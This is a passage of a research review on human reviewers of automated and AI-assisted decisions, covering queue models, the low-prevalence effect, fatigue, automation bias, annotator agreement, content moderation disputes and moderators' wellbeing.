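The paper's title refers to tasks that "slow down the workflow", but this example supports that only weakly. The waiting times exclude the work itself, which is faster with AI. When both are counted, a task takes about 1.55 hours with or without AI at 0.5 arrivals an hour. At 0.6 arrivals an hour, the AI-assisted team is slower by about one minute in 110. The difference would be larger if errors were rarer but took much longer to deal with. The argument is mathematical and uses no data from a real workplace, so how often this happens is an open question.

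In the model, AI can also stabilize a queue that is already unstable, provided it reduces the total human time per task, including checks and repairs, and is used on enough tasks. With the same figures and 1.1 tasks arriving an hour, a team that can do one hour of work per hour has a stable queue only if at least 61% of tasks use AI drafts. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the team remains overloaded even if every task uses them.

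A company can get this calculation wrong by counting only the work that comes back to the same team. In moderation, some wrong removals return as appeals, often to different staff, and many never return because the user gives up. The AI-assisted process then appears to save more time than it does, because other departments handle some of its mistakes and users put up with others.

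## Why reviewers miss errors

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a long queue leads reviewers to let drafts through unchecked. Real reviewers also miss errors in cases they have looked at. A moderator can miss harmful posts because they look like harmless ones, or because the moderator is reluctant to call anything harmful. These two causes need different remedies, and counting misses alone is not enough to distinguish them.

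### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures separately how well a moderator can tell harmful posts from harmless ones and how readily they call a post harmful. Suppose every post gives a moderator an impression of harm, weak or strong. Harmful posts give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions overlap, so a crude joke can seem worse than a veiled threat. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from harmful and harmless posts. The criterion, c, is how strong an impression has to be before the moderator calls a post harmful.

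Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of targets a reviewer finds) and the false alarm rate F (the share of other items the reviewer wrongly flags):

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a positive c means they lean towards answering "no".

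A moderator who finds 84% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a response bias (c) of 0. A colleague who finds 50% and wrongly flags 2.3% also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1. The colleague misses about three times as many harmful posts but is equally good at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. More training in what hate speech looks like might do little for the colleague, who needs a reason to flag posts more readily.

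### Why people miss rare targets

Prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, strongly affects the criterion. In a classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

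The table applies those two miss rates to 10,000 items, of which 100 are targets. With d′ assumed to be 3 in both rows, each miss rate determines the number of false alarms.

| Miss rate | Criterion | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as with common targets | 0.02 | 93 | 7 | 631 |
| 30%, as with rare targets | 0.98 | 70 | 30 | 66 |

The stricter reviewer misses 23 more targets but raises 565 fewer false alarms. Strictness therefore makes sense when targets are rare, unless a miss does at least 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio may well be lower when a miss leaves an insult up and a false alarm removes a joke, but it is probably much higher when the target is a tumour or a child crossing in front of a school bus.

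The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 American radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Prevalence was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment. But they missed more cancers in the clinic, even though they had more reason to be careful there because they believed the patients were real.

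*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right. When almost every "no" turns out to be correct, people learn that targets are rare. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

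The shift is probably smaller than estimated. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also obtained usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

A rival explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this explained the misses better than prevalence did. However, mind wandering should make people worse at telling targets from other items, and the meta-analysis found no reliable loss of that ability. Dewis and colleagues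 conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too.

### When people widen the definition instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a category more broadly, which is called prevalence-induced concept change. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, described by Lyu and colleagues, people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. They also judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more research proposals to be unethical when unethical proposals became rare.

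When targets are rare, whether people become stricter or looser about what counts as one depends mainly on what they know about prevalence. They become stricter if they learn from feedback or instructions that targets are rare. Without either, someone who keeps saying "no" cannot tell whether targets are rare or their own standard is too strict. They may then relax it, especially if the category has no sharp boundary, as with "blue" or "unethical". This loosening is weaker and less consistent than the shift towards strictness.

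Lyu and colleagues asked novices and medical professionals to identify blasts, abnormal cells that can indicate leukaemia, in images of blood cells. Blasts appeared in half the images at first, then in only 20%. Participants who received feedback became stricter about calling a cell a blast, though the professionals less so than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's judgments shifted much.

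The line between hate speech and acceptable speech is often unclear, and moderators seldom learn whether a particular decision was right. At the Phoenix contractor, for example, checkers reviewed only a small sample of decisions. Under these conditions, moderators might widen their definition of hate speech when hateful posts become rare, or they might not change it at all. The laboratory results do not show which would happen, so a platform would have to measure how its own moderators respond.

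### How routing sets the prevalence

The software that escalates cases determines the mix that reviewers see. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives a similar example from medicine, where about 0.5% of images in a breast screening programme might show cancer, but the share is much higher among images that an initial screening has marked as suspicious. A review queue of posts with middling scores may contain many harmful posts, while a random audit of posts the software left up may contain one harmful post in a thousand.

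Moderators are most likely to miss harmful posts during audits. If 10,000 audited posts include ten harmful ones and moderators miss three of them, the platform underestimates its software's error rate by 30%.

Changing a threshold also changes the prevalence of harmful posts in the queue. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 posts, 400 of them harmful, and moderators miss 7%, so they catch 372. The platform lowers the threshold to catch more, which adds 4,000 posts, only 80 of them harmful. Prevalence drops from 40% to under 10%. If the miss rate now rises above 22.5%, moderators will catch fewer harmful posts than before, despite reviewing five times as many posts. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator that estimates how many extra jobs a new threshold creates, but a platform also needs to know how the new mixture affects its moderators' judgement.

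Habits can carry over from one queue to the next. Twelve of the novices in the blood cell experiment started with the part that gave feedback, which ended with blasts in 20% of images. When the share returned to 50% and the feedback stopped, they stayed strict about calling a cell a blast for all 120 images. A moderator who moves from an audit to a queue full of violations could do the same. Remote agents may be affected too if a car's question nearly always has the same answer, though nobody has shown that this played a part in the Austin school bus case.

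### Long sessions and long shifts

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It led to rules such as giving airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

The best evidence from working specialists does not support strict limits of this kind. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most of them over two hours. They raised fewer false alarms as they went on, so the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start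 to 3.24% at the 200th. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

An earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found that cancer detection fell slightly, by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell more. Both results look more like radiologists applying a stricter standard for recall than losing their ability to spot cancer. The English specialists became more willing to recall women again after a break.

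Those specialists chose their own pace and breaks, which a moderator with a daily quota may not be able to do. That freedom may be what matters. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, resting when they wished, found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

Fatigue builds up over a shift or several days, and a short break may not cure it. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports differed seriously from the final interpretation, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. A larger study of 2.9 million examinations also found more serious discrepancies on longer shifts and with heavier workloads. Neither study assigned shifts at random, so harder cases could explain part of the difference. Still, the results are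 a reason to look closely at Aurora's 12-hour shifts and Waymo's night work, and they suggest that shorter shifts and fewer cases per person would help.

### Deferring to the machine

A rested reviewer with a well-chosen decision threshold can still make mistakes by trusting the software too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of this automation bias: commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

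*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real systems may make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

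Explanations and warnings do not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a laboratory task in which simulated AI advice was wrong for one type of image. People misjudged 35% of those images without a warning and 32% with one, while people who had no AI help misjudged 4%. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

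A more direct remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. The Swedish screening trial delayed showing the software's marks, but did not test the effect of the delay separately. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed their own readings after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Giving a first judgement therefore doesn't stop reviewers from deferring to the AI afterwards, but it leaves a record of when they do.

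*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. An employer can then count how often staff abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's result. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, especially where a reviewer would otherwise only approve a plan, as Motional's agents do. A company could limit the extra time by hiding the AI's answer in a random tenth of cases and comparing the results with the rest.

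*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* found that auditors of mental health services passed slightly more items after their employer introduced AI recommendations, and took 8.1 minutes per note instead of 8.8. The change occurred across the whole team. It could reflect deference to the AI or good advice from it, and a before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

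### Checking that finds nothing

Reviewers who check the machine's work can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent writing the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

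Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants fixed the defect in 28 and missed it or failed to repair it in 43. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

Lack of effort explains few of the missed errors. Participants ran their own checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but those checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have. In five tasks, participants produced such evidence but did not recognise it.

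A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are very small. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate from 9% to 18%. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another, though adjusting for this did not remove the drop after a correct task. Overall, participants fixed 40% of silent defects after a visible failure and 39% before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

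The participants were volunteers with at least basic Python skills, and the tasks were not part of their ordinary work. Some said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Even so, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect, so an employer should not rely on it to decide which reviews need a second look.

### Planted test items

An employer can counter the low-prevalence effect by planting targets with known answers among the real cases. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for letters, and each type of target appeared on 10% of real displays. In one experiment, planting 50 targets among 150 real displays raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%, but the task was so easy that they were rare anyway.

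Planted items improved detection even when the students got no feedback on them, apparently by making targets seem more common. This also explains why the result doesn't conflict with the meta-analysis, in which feedback made people stricter. Feedback on real cases teaches people that targets are rare, while feedback on planted targets teaches them the opposite.

The best test on people doing their usual work used DiagnosUs, a platform where annotators compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) assigned 290 annotators to different versions of a blood cell task. In every version, 20% of the unlabelled cells were blasts, and a third of all images were test items with feedback. When 20% of the test items were also blasts, annotators missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among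 the unlabelled cells. Raising the share of blasts in the test items to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Combining several annotators' answers does not always reduce misses. If each person independently misses 30% of targets, a majority vote of three misses about 22%. If each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. Epping and colleagues found the same effect in earlier laboratory data, where students missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence and adding votes made the result worse.

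A statistical correction worked better than more votes. Epping and colleagues asked some annotators for a probability instead of a yes or no. They used the test items to work out how far off each person's estimates were and adjusted the estimates to match. They then averaged nine adjusted estimates per image and adjusted the average again. Even when only 20% of the test items were blasts, the corrected labels missed about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms. Uncorrected yes-or-no labels from nine people missed 28%, and an image classifier trained on them missed 24%.

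Airports already plant test items using Threat Image Projection systems, which insert pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and identify them as tests immediately after the screener detects them. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

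Kunar and colleagues tried to reduce missed cancers by falsely telling students that they were missing about 40% of them while most people missed 20%. The students then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling cases with cancer from those without. An employer who used this method would also be deceiving staff about their performance.

If a moderator reviews 1,000 posts a day at 29 seconds each, 200 planted test posts add 1.6 hours of work, and every planted violation is one more disturbing post to look at. But the benefit is narrow. When Becker and colleagues had students search for two kinds of target but planted only one, the students got no better at detecting the other. A platform can only plant kinds of violation it already knows, so planting is least likely to help moderators catch a new slang term or an unfamiliar kind of threat.

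## How often reviewers agree, and how agreement can be raised

A planted test post needs a known right answer, but reviewers often disagree about the right answer to an edge case. Agreement is how often different reviewers give the same answer to the same case. Consistency over time is how often one reviewer gives the same answer again after a delay. Accuracy is how often an answer matches a reference answer that an employer or a group of experts has chosen. Two moderators who both leave up a veiled threat every time they see it are wrong, even though they agree with each other and are consistent over time.

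### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement looks impressive when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly say "leave it up" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

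Two moderators who each remove 10% of posts and agree on 90% of all posts have a kappa of only 0.44. By chance, both would remove 1% of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave up 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82). In 1,000 posts, each moderator removes 100, but only 50 are the same, so half of the posts that one moderator removes would have stayed up if the other had reviewed them. If each moderator removed half of all posts, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

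Tonneau and colleagues ran into this problem on Twitter. Their annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but the average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) across languages was 0.25. Scams were rare, and they were also harder to label consistently than adult content, where kappa was 0.71. For hate speech, kappa was 0.50.

Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when reviewers give ratings on a scale, or when each reviewer has judged only some of the cases. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. By convention, 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too unreliable to support conclusions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts had an alpha of 0.72 on whether AI answers were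 politically neutral and 0.65 on which way the answers leaned. The samples had only about 100 to 160 answers, so which side of 0.67 a score falls on means little.

### The same reviewer two weeks later

In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 texts in each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language, twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's answer 66.7% of the time. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so both figures would probably be higher on ordinary material.

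If people change 26% of their answers, two people with identical views would also disagree about 26% of the time. The crowdworkers disagreed with each other 33% of the time, so each person's own inconsistency could alone account for roughly three-quarters of their disagreement.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found a similar result for hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They had 22 bilingual annotators label 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart. The annotators gave the same answer 74.5% of the time (κ = 0.49), with individuals ranging from 20% to 91.6%. The group's majority vote was more consistent, at 88.4% of texts (κ = 0.77), because individual changes of mind partly cancel out.

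Reviewers can be more consistent with themselves than this. Experts who labelled abusive language under closer supervision had a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI answers were on a five-point scale, and their ratings never changed by more than one point when they saw a pair again. But their standards differed from each other's, and alpha between them was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

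### Disputed cases on Reddit

Crowdworkers have less reason to be careful than moderators who know their community. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals in the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, which are volunteer-run communities on Reddit. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same comment, and they treated the last action as correct.

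In their data, 13.5% of actions belonged to disputed cases, which they report as about one case in seven being disputed. A disputed comment has at least two actions, so no more than about 8% of the 3.7 million comments can have been disputed. However, a log shows a dispute only if a second moderator acts on the comment, so it can miss disagreements. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two small audits in which moderators judged the same comments separately. They disagreed on 13% of comments in one audit and 23% in the other, where kappa was 0.46.

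Disputes are most common where a moderator has to guess what somebody meant. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases with a usable reason in the log, and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which members of one subreddit target another, also made up a larger share of disputed cases. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disagreed about spam or formatting. Only 594,000 comments had a usable reason, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

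In many other disputes, people are correcting crude software. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it treated "tren" as a sign of a banned transgender topic. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93% of those the person directly approved what the bot had removed. But bots took about 1.9 million actions in total, and the published counts imply that people reversed at most 13% of them, though the rest may never have been reviewed by a person.

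The bot figures also conflict. Cases involving a bot supposedly account for only 46% of disputed actions. If both that figure and the 87% are right, disputes involving only people must average at least 27 actions each, which is hard to believe. Bots clearly cause many of the disputes, but their share is uncertain.

Moderators who overruled someone had on average 51 days more experience than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. But the gap is small, and senior moderators may instead make the final decision because of their rank.

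The researchers also gave six language models 24,000 cases, along with each subreddit's description and rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on an evenly split sample. The models scored 0.58 to 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.56 to 0.60 where a person and a bot had disagreed, and 0.39 to 0.52 where people had disagreed with each other.

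Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not help, because disputed cases are inherently hard. Their test supports this only weakly, because the models were small or older, did not see the surrounding thread, and performed poorly even on undisputed cases. Still, if the outcome depended on which moderator acted last, no model could reliably predict it from the text. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs, most were political or controversial, and the data end in November 2022.

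### Arabic posts removed by Facebook

Facebook applies one set of rules across many cultures, unlike a subreddit, whose moderators share a community. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, then said whether they personally thought it should be removed.

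Participants found a violation in 40.6% of judgements and personally favoured removal in 28.8%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.522 when they applied the rules and 0.366 when they gave their own opinions. The rules therefore increased agreement, but even people who shared a language and region still often disagreed.

Annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hate speech against Jews, but mostly disagreed with it about support for Palestinians and Palestinian armed groups. None of the ten annotators who reviewed a post with a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, personally wanted it removed. Facebook bans praise for people involved in terrorism, so its decision may have followed that rule, while the annotators saw ordinary mourning.

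The study does not show that Facebook gets 59% of its Arabic removals wrong, because the researchers recruited participants through one author's Facebook account, and the participants chose which of their removed posts to submit. Of the participants, 93% called Facebook "highly biased", and only 4% of responses came from Palestine. The sample included no posts that Facebook had left up. All the annotators were from the Arab world, so the gap could be cultural, or users anywhere might reject the same decisions.

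### Error or real difference

Some annotation researchers treat disagreement as error. They assume that each case has a right answer, which people miss because they are careless, the instructions are vague or the interface is confusing. This is plainly true of some edge cases. For example, the school bus in Austin had its signals on, regardless of what the agent thought.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that disagreement can also come from real differences in judgement, or from cases with several plausible answers, and that discarding it wastes information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference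 through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one 83% of the time, which suggests that most disagreement is between people with clear views. The two-week experiments weaken that inference, because someone can be sure of an answer and still give a different one two weeks later.

The best evidence that reviewers' judgements really differ comes from psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They used the same written scales and had a 90-minute calibration session beforehand. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, below a common minimum of 0.40. Replies about suicide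 and self-harm were among the most disputed.

One scale measured how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5, a stricter colleague gave it 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply should explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other said it was enough for the reply to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy.

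Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible. That may be true of the clinical dispute, but a company could settle the practical question by deciding whether replies must include the reminder. A written decision makes reviewers consistent, though it doesn't prove that the losing side was wrong. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which two clinicians labelled messages to mental health chatbots. All their pilot disagreements on one check came from two questions of definition, which one of the clinicians later settled in writing.

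It is hard to tell whether a particular disagreement reflects an error or a real difference in views. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed comparing each person's consistency over time with the agreement between people. If people are consistent over time but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent over time, the case is probably ambiguous or the work poor. Their own test did not confirm this, though the idea is sensible. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and their labels did not match the predicted pattern. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

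### When answers become training labels

Developers usually merge several reviewers' answers into one label, by majority vote or by averaging. For example, the Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar contains a surname that is also a caste insult. If one reviewer in five recognised the name, only about 10% of random three-person panels would have a majority who recognised it, and about 6% of five-person panels would. Adding votes makes the label more stable but less likely to reflect what the minority knows.

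Averaging reviewers' scores can produce a standard that none of them holds. If one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, and a model trained on that score learns neither psychiatrist's view of what an AI should say about its limits.

Noisy labels also distort measured accuracy. If 10% of yes-or-no reference labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A model that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes could score higher than either. Measured accuracy also depends on who the annotator is. In the chatbot study, the same AI judge missed 15.4% of the relevant cases (2 of 13) by the more experienced clinician's labels and 5.6% (1 of 18) by the other clinician's, though these counts are very small.

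A majority vote is more predictable than a single person's rating, so agreement between two people is not a strict ceiling for models, although it is often used as one. Koshy and colleagues trained a model to recognise toxic comments, and it matched individual ratings 82% of the time and the majority of five raters 87% of the time.

Keeping every reviewer's answer preserves the minority view and lets developers train a model to predict how opinion divides, though a platform still has to either remove a post or leave it up. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check of whether a set of labels is consistent with one shared truth, which helps developers decide when merging the answers is reasonable.

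### What each remedy costs and achieves

The table estimates the extra time for a moderator's daily load of 1,000 posts at 29 seconds each. The amounts in the middle column are assumptions.

| Remedy | Amount | Extra reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed rules | 3 more seconds per post | 50 minutes |
| Calibration sessions | One hour per five-day week | 12 minutes |
| Reference items | 100 a day | 48 minutes |
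| Panels for predicted disagreements | Second opinion on 30% of posts | 2.4 hours |
| Panels for predicted disagreements | Second opinion on 60% of posts | 4.8 hours |
| Double review | Second opinion on every post | 8.1 hours |

Each disagreement that needs a third vote adds at least another 29 seconds. The panel figures are probably too low, because disputed posts take longer than average.

There is fairly good evidence that **clearer rules** raise agreement. Besides the Arabic study, *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that specific criteria raised agreement on offensive tweets. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists using a written four-level scale for suicide risk reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.96, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most. Agreement was far higher than in Jafari's study, but the result covers only 20 posts, and judging the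 risk in a post is a different task from judging a reply.

Calibration sessions, in which reviewers compare their answers on practice cases, are cheap to run but have mixed results. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven reviewers judged about 400 items before a calibration round and 400 after. Six of them moved closer to the reference answers, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got slightly worse and left the panel. The study had no group without calibration, so practice alone could explain the gains.

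Reviewers can also agree with each other without matching the reference answer. Two annotators in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) agreed more after training but still matched few of the original labels, partly because the training taught a stricter standard than the one behind those labels. Calibration for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) didn't force annotators to agree on such cases but taught them when to mark a case as undecidable, which is equivalent to teaching a moderator when to escalate.

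Reference items catch careless reviewers more reliably than they measure judgement on edge cases. Magdy and colleagues used 50 posts with obvious answers as reference items and rejected annotators who got fewer than 80% right. Those who passed averaged 94% on these items, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) on the real posts was only 0.522. Harder reference items would test judgement better, but someone would first have to decide the correct answers.

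**Double review** is the most expensive remedy. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time, make independent mistakes and call in an equally good third when they disagree, the final answer is right 97% of the time. Double review doesn't catch mistakes that both reviewers make, including those caused by an unclear rule. Discussion can help with these. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample from the social network Bluesky. They settled 21 by talking, which also improved their guidelines, and a third person decided the other ten. Appeals also lead to a second review, but only for users who complain.

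### Panels for predicted disagreements

Under double review, most of the extra time goes to posts that nobody would dispute. Venire, which Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit, is designed to find the posts that moderators would disagree on. Its model is trained on past decisions, each tagged with the moderator who made it, and predicts how every member of the team would rule on a new comment. Venire recommends a panel if it predicts that the team would be split, or if the first moderator's decision goes against the predicted majority. Panel members cannot see one another's votes until they have cast their own.

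In a simulation with about 16,000 comments that five people each had rated for toxicity, using panels for just over 30% of cases matched the majority about as often as using panels for every case. In a second simulation, which was closer to real moderation, crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit, and about 60% of cases needed panels to achieve the same result. The model that predicted which comments would divide people was right 62% of the time, no better than the crowdworkers themselves.

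Extra votes worked best on cases where the first decision went against the predicted majority. Choosing the comments most likely to split the team did little for consistency, because when opinion is evenly divided, an extra vote is almost as likely to be for the minority view as for the majority. It did expose more disagreements, though, which a team could use to improve its rules. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests a related approach that uses disagreement among AI agents to predict disagreement among people.

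Both simulations count the majority's answer as correct, so Venire could make decisions more consistent without better representing minority views. It could also miss mistakes that the moderator and the model share. Six moderators tried it on real comments, and four treated the model's agreement with them as a reason not to start a panel. If the moderator and the model both misread a new slang term in the same way, nobody else reviews the comment.

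Even moderators who liked the idea worried about time. Of eight the researchers interviewed beforehand, five mentioned workload and three mentioned delay. One said that after three days "the post is gone", and another suggested using panels to reverse decisions that had already taken effect. Reviewing decisions afterwards would also suit driverless cars, which cannot wait for a vote at a junction. A second agent could judge recorded questions later, so the company could learn how often its agents disagree.

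## What the work does to reviewers

Every extra vote on a violent video means another person has to watch it. Moderators describe nightmares, anxiety and low mood, and many blame what they see at work. Many also have strict targets, low pay and insecure contracts, which can make people ill even without disturbing content, so the cause of moderators' distress is much harder to establish than the distress itself.

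### Four kinds of harm

Psychological distress covers anxiety, low mood and trouble coping, whatever the cause. The main surveys of moderators measure it with CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or below is in the non-clinical range, 13 or above is associated with clinical depression, and 25 or above indicates severe distress.

Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering, including through images and text. On the Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale, people rate how much they agree with 17 statements, for example that most people are not trustworthy. Totals run from 17 to 85, and a higher total means more symptoms.

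A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Since 2013 the American diagnostic manual has counted repeated exposure to the details of such events through pictures or video, but only when the exposure is part of a person's job. A questionnaire can suggest PTSD, but a clinician has to interview the person to diagnose it.

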